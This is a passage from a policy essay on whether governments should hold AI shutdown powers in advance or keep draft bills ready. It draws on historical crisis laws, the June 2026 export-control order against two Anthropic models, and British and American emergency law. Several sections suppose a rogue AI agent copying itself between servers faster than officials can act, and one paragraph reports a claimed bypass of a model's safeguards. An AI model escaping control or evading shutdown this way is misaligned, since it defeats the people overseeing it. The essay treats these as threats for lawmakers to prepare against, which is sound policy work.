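| Revised bill, 21 September | $700 billion | The same, plus any other financial instrument needed for market stability, after consulting the Fed's chairman | Adds a study by Congress's auditors; still no review by courts |
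| Act, 3 October | $700 billion, in instalments | Essentially the same as on 21 September | Auditors, a special inspector general, a congressional panel, limits on executive pay |

The phrase "any other financial instrument" proved the most useful in the Act. It first appeared in the bill on 21 September, in the middle of the crisis. Jester and colleagues credit it with allowing the government to invest directly in banks and, later that year, in the car industry. Swagel thinks the first bill would also have allowed bank investments, because shares in a company that issues mortgages are arguably mortgage-related. He may be right, but that argument would have been a weak legal basis for spending $250 billion. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Neel Kashkari on the Financial Crisis*, Kashkari explained in 2009 that the Treasury had worked with Congress to build in "tremendous flexibility" because the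 crisis was so unpredictable.

Having a text ready was not enough to get it passed. By 27 September, negotiators had turned the three pages into a much longer bill, with the agreement of both parties' leaders. Two days later the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day. Kashkari told Marketplace that constituents' calls to members had run 99 to one against the rescue, but were closer to evenly split after share prices fell. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 October. By then the bill also contained tax incentives for energy production and an extension of various expiring provisions, according to its title in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008). The House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171.

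The Treasury then spent the money on bank shares instead of the mortgage assets that Paulson had told Congress he would buy. Swagel insists that Paulson did intend to buy the assets. He planned to use a reverse auction, in which banks compete to sell at the lowest price. But there were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities to price, and the first auction would have come in December and bought perhaps a few hundred million dollars' worth. At the pace officials expected after that, spending the fund could have taken two years or more. Buying shares was quicker and had more effect per dollar, since Jester and colleagues estimate that a dollar invested in a bank supports eight to twelve dollars of lending. Treasury staff and their lawyers finished the terms for buying shares between 9 and 13 October, and the heads of the nine largest banks accepted them on the 13th. Paulson cancelled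 the auctions in November.

The spring memo still helped. When Treasury and Fed staff met in September, they already knew the four options, including the one that eventually worked, and had argued over them for weeks. But they could not tell from a list of concepts how long an auction would take or how many people the programme would need. Kashkari guessed a dozen, and six months later the programme had hired 140. A proper draft, with a plan for carrying it out, would probably have revealed in April that the auctions were a problem, and Paulson might not have staked the bill on them. He might have done so anyway. Swagel is certain that a proposal to buy into the banks would have won no Republican votes in the House.

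Holding the plan back may also have hurt the economy. To get its powers, the Treasury had to say that the economy was close to collapse, and Paulson and Bernanke did so, first in private and then in public testimony. Swagel believes that this contributed to the sudden halt in spending that autumn, though he doesn't say by how much.

A different law from the same year better supports gabsherm's claim. In July 2008, when the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came under pressure, Paulson asked Congress for money to support them and for stronger powers for their regulator. The administration had wanted stronger regulation of the two companies for years, and the crisis led Congress to pass the law within three weeks. On 7 September the regulator used it to take control of both companies. According to Swagel, nobody had thought of using that power so soon.

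### The PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. His administration had sent Congress a draft on 19 September, which was too long and technical to have been written in eight days without drawing on older material.

Several parts of the PATRIOT Act clearly came from earlier proposals. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another. Congress left them out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law, loosened the rules for criminal cases in 1998, and extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence in the 2001 act. In 2000 the administration proposed applying the rules for recording dialled telephone numbers to the internet and making the court orders valid across the country. The PATRIOT Act did both. Its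 money laundering provisions drew on bills that had stalled in Congress before the attacks.

Congress also changed the draft a good deal in five weeks. The administration wanted to detain non-citizens indefinitely if the Attorney General certified them as terrorism suspects. The Act gave the government seven days to bring charges or begin deportation, although it allowed longer detention after that in some cases. The draft would have permitted foreign intelligence surveillance if gathering such intelligence was "a purpose" of an investigation, and Congress changed this to "a significant purpose". It also set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

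This is the best of gabsherm's three examples, but it should worry anyone who wants to prepare texts. Congress had considered some of these proposals in calm conditions and declined to pass them. By October 2001 their merits had changed little, but members were less willing to refuse the administration. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more restrained version on 3 October. Nine days later the House leadership replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's, which members had hardly any time to read before they voted. Both texts were ready, and the House passed the one with stronger backing.

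### The Solarium Commission and cyber incident reporting

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to work out a national strategy for defence against cyberattacks. Its March 2020 report made more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents. In December 2020 the public learned that hackers had got into US government departments through software from SolarWinds. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022.

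The Act kept the central idea that companies running critical infrastructure must report serious attacks to the federal government, but Congress worked out much of the rest after the hack. One 2021 Senate bill would have given companies 24 hours to report an attack, while the Act gives them 72 hours, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The requirement to report ransom payments had obvious appeal after ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line, in May 2021. Congress dropped the reporting provisions from the annual defence bill that December and passed them three months later in a spending package.

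This law took 15 months to pass, which is too slow for an emergency like an AI model copying itself between servers. Even then, companies didn't have to report until the federal cybersecurity agency made detailed rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, so three and a half years after the vote, no company was yet required to report.

gabsherm adds that the government carried out roughly 80 per cent of the Commission's recommendations over five years. Even if the figure is right, it says little about crises. The largest single group, about two dozen, went into the defence bill that both houses of Congress approved in early December 2020, days before the SolarWinds hack became public. Good drafts and an annual bill that nearly always passes were enough, and no emergency was necessary. That is encouraging for people who write AI legislation, but it supports ordinary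 lawmaking rather than a text held in reserve.

### The Kigali Amendment

Chatham House's example of an off-the-shelf text is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases found mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to Chatham House, a full American-led draft was ready years before states agreed on it in October 2016.

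Drafts of the HFC amendment existed for years before it was adopted. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed one in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed another the same year. By 2015 there were four competing proposals, including one from India and one from the European Union. The final text kept their common idea of phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, but its timetable, which the countries had been arguing about, did not come from any one draft. It splits developing countries into two groups, one freezing its use of HFCs in 2024 and the other, which includes India and several Gulf states, in 2028. The North American draft had put all developing countries on one schedule.

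Governments agreed the Kigali Amendment without a crisis, after seven years of negotiation. They wanted to cut HFCs because these gases warm the climate. HFCs do very little damage to ozone, which is why industry had adopted them, so Chatham House is wrong to present the amendment as a faster route to protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol probably made agreement easier, because it already had reporting rules, a fund for poorer countries and a long record of compliance. This fits Chatham House's third condition, that bodies able to enforce an agreement should exist beforehand, much better than it fits the idea of a draft kept ready for an emergency.

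### Prepared texts that nobody used

Someone who looks for an earlier proposal resembling a famous crisis law will usually find one, because members of Congress introduce more than ten thousand bills in a typical two-year term, and think tanks and agencies add many more proposals. To measure how much a ready text helps, a researcher would have to start with the prepared texts, including the forgotten ones, and count how many became law after a relevant shock. Neither gabsherm nor Chatham House offers such a count.

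Some prepared plans go unused in a crisis, as one of the Treasury's did in 2008. On 31 March it published a plan for reorganising American financial regulation, which it had been working on since at least the previous October, when it asked for public comments. The plan was more finished than the Break the Glass memo, and it concerned the industry that was about to fail. But in September, Swagel writes, everyone understood that it was the wrong time for fundamental changes, and officials only tried to make sure that their emergency measures did not conflict with the plan. Congress did not pass its major reform of financial regulation until July 2010. The plan was meant to prevent the next crisis, so it was of little use to officials in the middle of one. Drafters of AI law could easily make the same mistake by preparing a licensing system when ministers will need an order to a data centre.

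A prepared text sometimes fails even when it fits the event. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senator Dianne Feinstein already had a model for a response, the federal assault weapons ban in force from 1994 to 2004. She introduced an updated version in January with the President's support, but the Senate rejected it 60 to 40 in April. The opposition was organised and permanent, and the shock did not weaken it long enough for the ban to pass. AI companies with large lobbying budgets could resist a shutdown law in the same way, unless the crisis frightened them too.

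During the pandemic, having a text ready helped in Britain but was not enough internationally. Britain adapted a draft written for an influenza outbreak into its Coronavirus Act 2020, and Parliament could turn it into law within days. Internationally, states already had the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement in force since 2007, and the World Health Organization declared an emergency under them in January 2020. Chatham House describes what followed as improvisation, with Sweden relying on voluntary measures while China pursued zero cases, and with no body able to make governments cooperate.

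### Whether the ready text fits, and whom it serves

These failures count against gabsherm's "almost entirely", but they are consistent with a weaker claim, that once a legislature has decided to act, a text that already exists has a large advantage over one that nobody has written. This advantage does not depend on the text's quality. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, note that congressional hearings in 2008 focused narrowly on Paulson's proposal, and that Congress did not invite independent witnesses who had other ideas about how to help the banks, or whether to. Many academic economists were arguing at the time for investing in the banks directly. The Treasury came to agree within days of the Act's passage, so the hearings had concentrated on the less workable plan.

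The PATRIOT Act of 2001 also only partly matched the problem it followed. The 9/11 Commission later found that government agencies had failed to share and act on information they already held. Some sections of the act addressed this by letting criminal investigators and intelligence officers share more information. Others gave the agencies new powers to collect information, which they had wanted for years and which had much less to do with why the plot went undetected.

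A drafter's own interests also get into the text. The Treasury's three pages would have made the Secretary's decisions "nonreviewable" by any court. Congress, helped by two weeks and widespread public anger, added so many layers of oversight that Treasury staff joked about the overseers outnumbering the people running the programme. With only two days, it might have let the clause through. Swagel says the Treasury meant the text only as a starting point, and admits that sending something so sparse was a mistake. But even a starting point matters, because members spend their limited time removing its worst features and have little left to consider whether a different approach would be better.

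gabsherm points out that the successful drafters in all three examples were insiders. The Treasury wrote the bank bill, and the Justice Department led the work on the anti-terrorism draft. Four members of the Solarium Commission, including both chairmen, were sitting legislators who could carry its proposals into the defence bill themselves. None of these cases involves a government taking up a campaign group's finished bill in an emergency. An organisation such as ControlAI can still influence the result if an official or legislator adopts its text beforehand, but that person will then have a say in what the text contains.

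## Why not enact the powers now, or use general emergency law?

A prepared draft still has to pass a vote during a crisis, and a government can lose that vote, as the US government did in the House in 2008. It could avoid this risk by enacting a standby power now. It could also decide that it needs no new law, because presidents and ministers already hold wide emergency powers over companies and property. The US government relied on existing law in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. That episode is the best evidence so far of how general powers work when used on an AI company.

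### What an enacted power adds

An official who already holds a shutdown power can use it within hours, while even a finished bill needs days and a majority willing to pass it. The power is most useful when an AI agent's copies are on known machines and the damage grows daily. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that if an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than anyone can find it and issue an order, cutting off the old ones probably won't work. Even an existing shutdown power is too slow for that agent. If a company keeps selling a dangerous model for weeks, a prepared bill is fast enough.

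Enacting the power early also gives companies a reason to prepare. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that no law guarantees that the developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials must also work out before they issue an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Officials could settle much of this beforehand and rehearse it, but an unpassed bill cannot require companies to take part.

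Some of that work needs no emergency power. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would cope with a loss of control over an AI system, the theft of a model's weights, and the use of a model to make biological weapons. It noted that AI risks were absent from the National Preparedness Report. Its ten recommendations included a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with company employees, response plans for particular scenarios, and drills. A government could do most of this with a budget and a few dozen staff, whichever form of law it preferred.

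The other argument for acting now is that legislators can debate the power calmly, though less calmly than they once could have. Frazier and his co-author, Lisa Klaassen, cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause development. A debate in 2027 would take place under that pressure, but it would still be better than one held over a weekend while an AI model was out of control.

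### Misuse and vague triggers

Governments use standing emergency powers for purposes that few people had in mind when the legislature granted them. The Federal Power Act allows the US Energy Department to keep a power plant running in an emergency. In May 2025 the department used it to stop a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, from closing. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), the department relied on a report that the region faced an "elevated risk" of shortages that summer under certain conditions. The report was meant to help states and grid operators plan, and it could not show whether any particular plant was necessary. An AI law triggered by "elevated risk" would be just as easy to invoke, since an evaluator could say that most new frontier models pose an elevated risk.

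An official can also use a power as a threat without ever invoking it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the 1950 act against the company in a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted those restrictions removed. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. A minister with a dormant shutdown power could make the same kind of threat in any negotiation. If the power existed only in a draft bill, the minister would first have to persuade a legislature to pass it.

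A narrow trigger would reduce both dangers, but there is no agreement yet on what it should be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. Frazier and Klaassen consider it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. A legislature can simply decide the first two, but the third depends partly on technical knowledge that doesn't exist yet. A CyberScoop commentary objects that the AI Kill Switch Act gives the federal cybersecurity agency far too much discretion. A drafter who removes that discretion has to replace it with something measurable, and revenue and computing power are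 among the few things that anyone can measure, though they are poor guides to danger.

Critics also raise a security objection. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it aims to prevent, and the CyberScoop commentary warns of new weaknesses throughout the digital systems that people depend on. The objection is serious if the law requires a channel that lets outsiders turn a model off, because an attacker could find it. It is weaker if officials send the order to a company's own staff, who can already switch off their servers.

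A prepared draft only delays these problems. Once a legislature passes it, it becomes a standing power with whatever trigger it contains, and officials can misuse it from then on. But the delay gives them less time to do so. If a legislature instead enacts the power in 2027 and the first real emergency comes in 2035, several governments will have held it over eight years without needing it.

### Export controls as an off switch

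On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department and within hours withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect a global kill switch, though Congress had never voted for one. The department did not publish the order or its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reaches the same conclusion. Under that Act, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once. Commerce had sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access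 to a frontier model.

Export law fit the case poorly. A model's weights are fairly clearly an exportable technology. But when someone abroad queries a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to such use. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have shut out some of Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including people the company might need to repair the fault.

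Export law also controls who receives a technology, whereas in an emergency the government may need to stop the technology from running. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied with the letter and kept both models running for every American. Such an order would not stop a model that was copying itself between American servers.

No court tested any of this, because Anthropic chose to negotiate. The department let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. The two sides never publicly agreed on the facts. The administration said someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained something close to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*,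 notes that the government presented its evidence orally and never published a standard for issuing or ending the order.

Maldonado uses the episode to argue for a statute with written notice, a chance to fix the fault, deadlines and an appeal. She would also make the government show that the dangerous capability isn't already available in foreign models or in open-weight ones, which anyone can download and no government can recall. That test is sensible for a flaw like June's but wrong for a model that has escaped its developer, because the danger then comes from what that particular copy is doing.

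Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials are left with blunt tools because they lack a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies. R Street Institute worries that the government can now shut models down whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Both criticisms are fair, but the government did use existing law to take two of the world's most capable models offline in one evening in June, so it already has the power to do this.

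### Other American powers

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the President make companies accept federal contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). It is much better suited to ordering a cloud company to lend computing power or engineers to a containment effort than to ordering a shutdown, because its main purpose is to get things made. For a shutdown, government lawyers could argue that the President's related power to allocate materials, services and facilities covers taking a data centre away from one customer. Presidents have stretched the Act before. In 2023 Joe Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. The Mercatus Center called this a significant overreach, and Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025. The Roosevelt Institute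 (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Energy Department used the Act to order an oil company to resume pumping in California over the objections of state regulators.

The Act is also not always in force. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and lists lapses of ten months in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025. Most of its powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, and a bill before Congress proposed extending them for five years. An emergency plan that relies on the Act needs an alternative for periods when the Act has lapsed.

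The President can also declare a national emergency simply by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the declaration may make powers in other statutes available, and that those statutes often set the real limits. The most relevant statute for an AI company is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the President to block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. It applies only when the threat comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The Act could therefore reach a Chinese developer, or a foreign customer who rents American servers, but probably not a model that an American company built and lost control of in the United States.

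The 1977 Act also exempts "informational materials", such as films and publications. When Trump used the Act against the video app TikTok in 2020, federal judges blocked him partly because of that exemption, and an AI company could argue that a model's answers are information too. Congress later passed a law specifically about TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. In February 2026 the Court ruled that the 1977 Act does not authorise tariffs. Judges have been more willing to accept a drastic measure when Congress had clearly voted for it, which supports both standby powers and prepared drafts.

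State governors have broad powers within their borders. California's governor can proclaim an emergency over cyberterrorism, suspend some state laws and commandeer private property, which might include a server. But the governor's orders have no force outside California, and the model may be running in Virginia. Conflicting federal law would also override them. Many state legislatures cut back governors' emergency powers after the pandemic. Governor Newsom's decision to seek a specific AI shutdown power suggests he did not think his general powers were enough.

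Thirty-five state constitutions also contain a clause granting powers to keep government going after a disaster. The clauses are variants of a template that the federal government circulated during the Cold War, and the template was very successful as a model law. But legislatures have hardly ever invoked the clauses, and courts have not settled which events trigger them. A standby AI power could also go decades with little use and with its triggers unsettled.

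Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity if it escaped tomorrow. They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, after detection, disconnection by the companies involved, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre's operator, and a forced disconnection from the network. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. If the companies refuse to act, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

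### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. In a crisis, ministers would therefore look first to existing laws, the broadest of which is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning activities, confiscating or destroying property, and creating offences. Normally the monarch makes these regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay.

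The conditions are strict. An emergency must be happening or about to happen. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to welfare includes deaths and the disruption of energy, money, communications, transport or health services. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and each regulation must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can quash them. The longest prison sentence for breaking them is three months.

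No government has used the emergency powers in the 2004 Act, largely because another law has always seemed more convenient. In the pandemic, ministers imposed lockdowns under a public health Act from 1984 and took further powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the Commons, told members that legal experts thought use of the 2004 Act could be challenged because the government had known about the problem early enough to legislate. That reading is debatable, since none of the Act's conditions concerns foresight. Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, suspected that ministers simply preferred a law that gave Parliament less control.

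The Act could work well against the hosting company that refuses to disconnect a copied model. A minister could sign a regulation on Monday afternoon ordering the company to cut the connection and hand over the disks. Copies that were attacking hospitals would easily meet the definition of an emergency, but if the copies were merely running, the minister would need evidence that they threatened serious damage, and in the first days there might be none. The company's lawyers would also use Rees-Mogg's argument against a government that had spent years preparing for this incident, asking why it had not sought the power from Parliament earlier.

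### Ackerman, Gross, and Posner and Vermeule

American legal scholars argued about setting emergency rules in advance after the attacks of September 2001, and their disagreement applies to AI with little change. Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), feared that each attack would lead to harsher permanent laws. He wanted legislatures to agree beforehand on a regime of broad but very brief powers. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for about two months, but further extensions would need 60 per cent, then 70, then 80, so that eventually just over a fifth of members could end it.

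The votes on the PATRIOT Act suggest that Ackerman's system would have done little to restrain Congress in the first weeks of the emergency but a good deal later. In October 2001, about 84 per cent of voting House members supported the act, enough to meet even the highest of his thresholds. In December 2005, 59 per cent supported the bill to renew its expiring powers, which was too few to meet the lowest.

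Ackerman's argument favours a standby power, because legislators are more likely to accept fair limits before they know who will be in office. A prepared draft can include the same rising majorities, but a government can delete them just before introducing the bill. Publishing the draft early and getting the opposition to endorse it would offer some protection by making the deletion embarrassing.

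Oren Gross took nearly the opposite view in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He argued that if lawyers stretch the law to fit every emergency, the changes outlast the emergency. Officials who face a true catastrophe should instead sometimes break the law openly, admit it, and let the public decide afterwards whether to forgive them. A legislature might indemnify them, a jury might acquit them, or voters might remove them from office. In 1861, without asking Congress, Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention. He defended his decision publicly, and Congress gave its authorisation two years later. The risk of punishment is supposed to make officials hesitate, though the public may forgive too easily when the victims are unpopular.

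The problem with applying Gross's approach to AI is that the government usually needs a private company's help. The third host in the earlier example refused because it feared a lawsuit from its customer, and a minister's assurance that Parliament will probably approve is no defence in court. Legislatures can forgive people afterwards, but democracies generally do not let them punish a company for having refused an order that had no legal force. A much smaller bill based on Gross's theory would still be useful. Without giving officials any new powers, it would protect companies that cooperated in good faith, compensate customers who lost service, and make the minister account for what happened.

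Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that rules of either sort restrain the executive in a crisis. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts defer to the executive because it has the information and can act fast, and that public opinion and elections restrain it instead. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is good evidence for their view. It required Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, and Congress ignored that duty for decades. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran year after year. June's export order also fits their theory, since the legal doubts had no effect while the models were off.

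The courts' rulings on TikTok and tariffs count against the strong form of Posner and Vermeule's theory. But the tariff ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, so they may be right about the weeks that matter most in an AI emergency. If they are, the safeguards in a draft would protect less than its drafters hope, and not enacting a power would protect less than critics think, because a determined president will find some other statute. Officials could still use the draft to see whom to call and what to order. If it were published, voters could also use it to judge what the president did.

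### When a draft is the better choice

A legislature can enact some measures now and keep others as drafts. Duties that take time to carry out belong in law now, including keeping a working means of shutdown, reporting incidents and preserving evidence. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, defends a similar approach, in which governments build expertise, gather information and acquire flexible legal authority early while avoiding heavy regulation. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That is plausible for reporting rules but less plausible for a shutdown power, given how the June order harmed Anthropic's customers. Even so, a narrow power to make a host disconnect a particular system for a few days, with quick review by a judge, seems worth enacting, because a bill introduced during an emergency could not pass in time.

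A draft is better than an enacted law for drastic measures, such as halting all large training runs in a country or taking control of its data centres. Governments would seldom need these powers and could do a great deal of harm with them. Nobody can yet define the right trigger, and few legislatures would agree to the powers today. Such measures also take days to organise whatever the law says, so waiting for a vote delays them less than it would delay an order to a single host. A draft is also the only option where a government has refused to legislate, as Britain's has.

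British officials could combine the two approaches under the 2004 Act. They would prepare unsigned emergency regulations addressed to hosting companies, and a bill to replace them. The regulations could take effect on the first day of a crisis and last for 30 days if both Houses approved them within a week. Parliament would then have about four weeks to examine the bill instead of one day.

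## Who should write the text, and who should look after it?

If a government wants a prepared draft, a ministry is the obvious choice to write it. But most of the AI texts published so far were written by others, including members of Congress, a campaign group and two AI companies. Whoever writes the text, someone has to keep it usable for years, and both governments and campaign groups have failed to do this.

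### Ministries and their lawyers

Government lawyers know how to write a power that fits existing law and survives a challenge in court. In Britain, a department settles the policy and its lawyers then instruct the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose specialists draft nearly all government bills. These lawyers routinely catch mistakes like those in ControlAI's draft.

Officials who draft these laws know less about AI systems, and they work for the minister who will use the power. That relationship led to the US Treasury's 2008 clause barring courts from reviewing its decisions, and to Britain's Regulation 18B, which officials drafted before the Second World War. Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary detain people without trial if he was satisfied that it was necessary for public safety or defence. MPs from several parties attacked it at the end of October 1939, and within a month the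 government issued a narrower version that required reasonable cause to believe the person had hostile origins or associations. MPs had some leverage because either House could annul a regulation.

State agencies in California worked quickly in 2026 because the governor gave them a deadline. Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November, Kuang reports, and the recommendations came out two days later. The Office of Emergency Services was a good choice because it handles fires and earthquakes, and its staff know what happens when tired people have to carry out an order at night. The agencies could also start from the vetoed 2024 bill, which advocacy groups had sponsored. Even so, they drafted no clauses in two months, and Newsom's successor can drop their recommendations.

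### Legislators and their committees

Legislators can turn a text into law themselves, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. The best recent example of their drafting is the FRONTIER Act. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing it. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

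Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the broader act. They dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. They also closed a large gap that remains in the AI Kill Switch Act. The June draft identified companies by revenue alone, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. Under the July bill, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to report incidents, and spending on AI counts in deciding who has the heavier duties.

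The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is also better drafted on one point, because it expressly covers models that a company uses only internally. The Secretary of Commerce would need to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could then last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

The revision also removed the June draft's protection for employees who report dangers. The July bill sets up a confidential channel for these reports, but an employee could still be fired for telling the government about a dangerous model. The removal may have been an oversight or a concession to win a cosponsor. Either way, outsiders could not object until the bill was public.

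Seven weeks is very fast for Congress, but it was the time needed to revise a finished text that two parties had already negotiated. It also doesn't measure how long passage takes. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Individual members of Congress are poorly placed to look after a draft law because their bills lapse at the end of each Congress, their staff leave for better-paid jobs, and they lose elections. A committee lasts longer, and it could hold a hearing on the draft every year. Congress also employs nonpartisan drafting lawyers who work for any member. But a committee usually lacks people who know how companies train and run models, so it depends on whoever sends in comments, and the AI companies can afford to send the most.

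### AI security institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for their governments. Their staff are among the few people outside the companies who know what these models can do. They would also know what evidence an official could realistically have on the first day of an incident. They are therefore well placed to write the technical parts of an emergency text, such as the definition of a loss of control or the method for checking that a copy of a model has stopped running.

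It would be risky to let the government AI testing institutes write the whole text. They have few lawyers, and they depend largely on companies' cooperation to see models before release. An institute that publicly proposed a severe shutdown clause might find the next company slower to give its testers access. Each institute answers to a minister or secretary whose department also wants a successful AI industry.

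The American center also has a weak legal basis. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A body without a statute can be shut down quickly. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, existed under an executive order, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members by memo while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

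### The public-health lawyers of 2001

Governments can also commission outside experts. The closest precedent for AI is the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, which university lawyers wrote for American states in the autumn of 2001. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September, someone sent anthrax spores through the post, killing five people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, asked the Center for Law and the Public's Health at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities for a text that states could adapt. Gostin (2002) explains in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* that he and his colleagues thought the states needed a model law because legislatures had added to their health laws disease by disease for a century, and some of those laws prevented officials from sharing data with neighbouring states.

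The Center finished its first draft on 23 October, six weeks after the attacks and 19 days after doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case, but the lawyers had started well before that. CIDRAP News' *Thompson presents model state legislation for public health emergencies* reported that the CDC had been leading the work for six months. Aryanpur's *Law Professor Drafts Legislation with CDC* reported that a Georgetown spokeswoman told the student newspaper Gostin had been drafting such a law for several years. Experts had discussed state emergency powers at a conference in April 2001, and two simulated attacks, one with smallpox and one with plague, had exposed weaknesses in the public health system. Gostin was also working on a general model health law, but the emergency act came first because the general law was not due until late 2003 and nobody wanted to wait two years.

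Under the act, a governor could declare a public health emergency if bioterrorism or a new or returning disease threatened large numbers of people. Officials could then quarantine people, close buildings and take over medical supplies. Publishing the first draft early improved the text. Doctors, hospitals, AIDS campaigners, opponents of vaccination and privacy advocates criticised it, and the Center for Law and the Public's Health published a second draft on 21 December. Its *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act Transmittal Letter* (2001) lists the main changes. The drafters clarified the definition of an emergency, removed criminal penalties from the sections on vaccination, testing and treatment, and gave people in quarantine stronger procedural rights.

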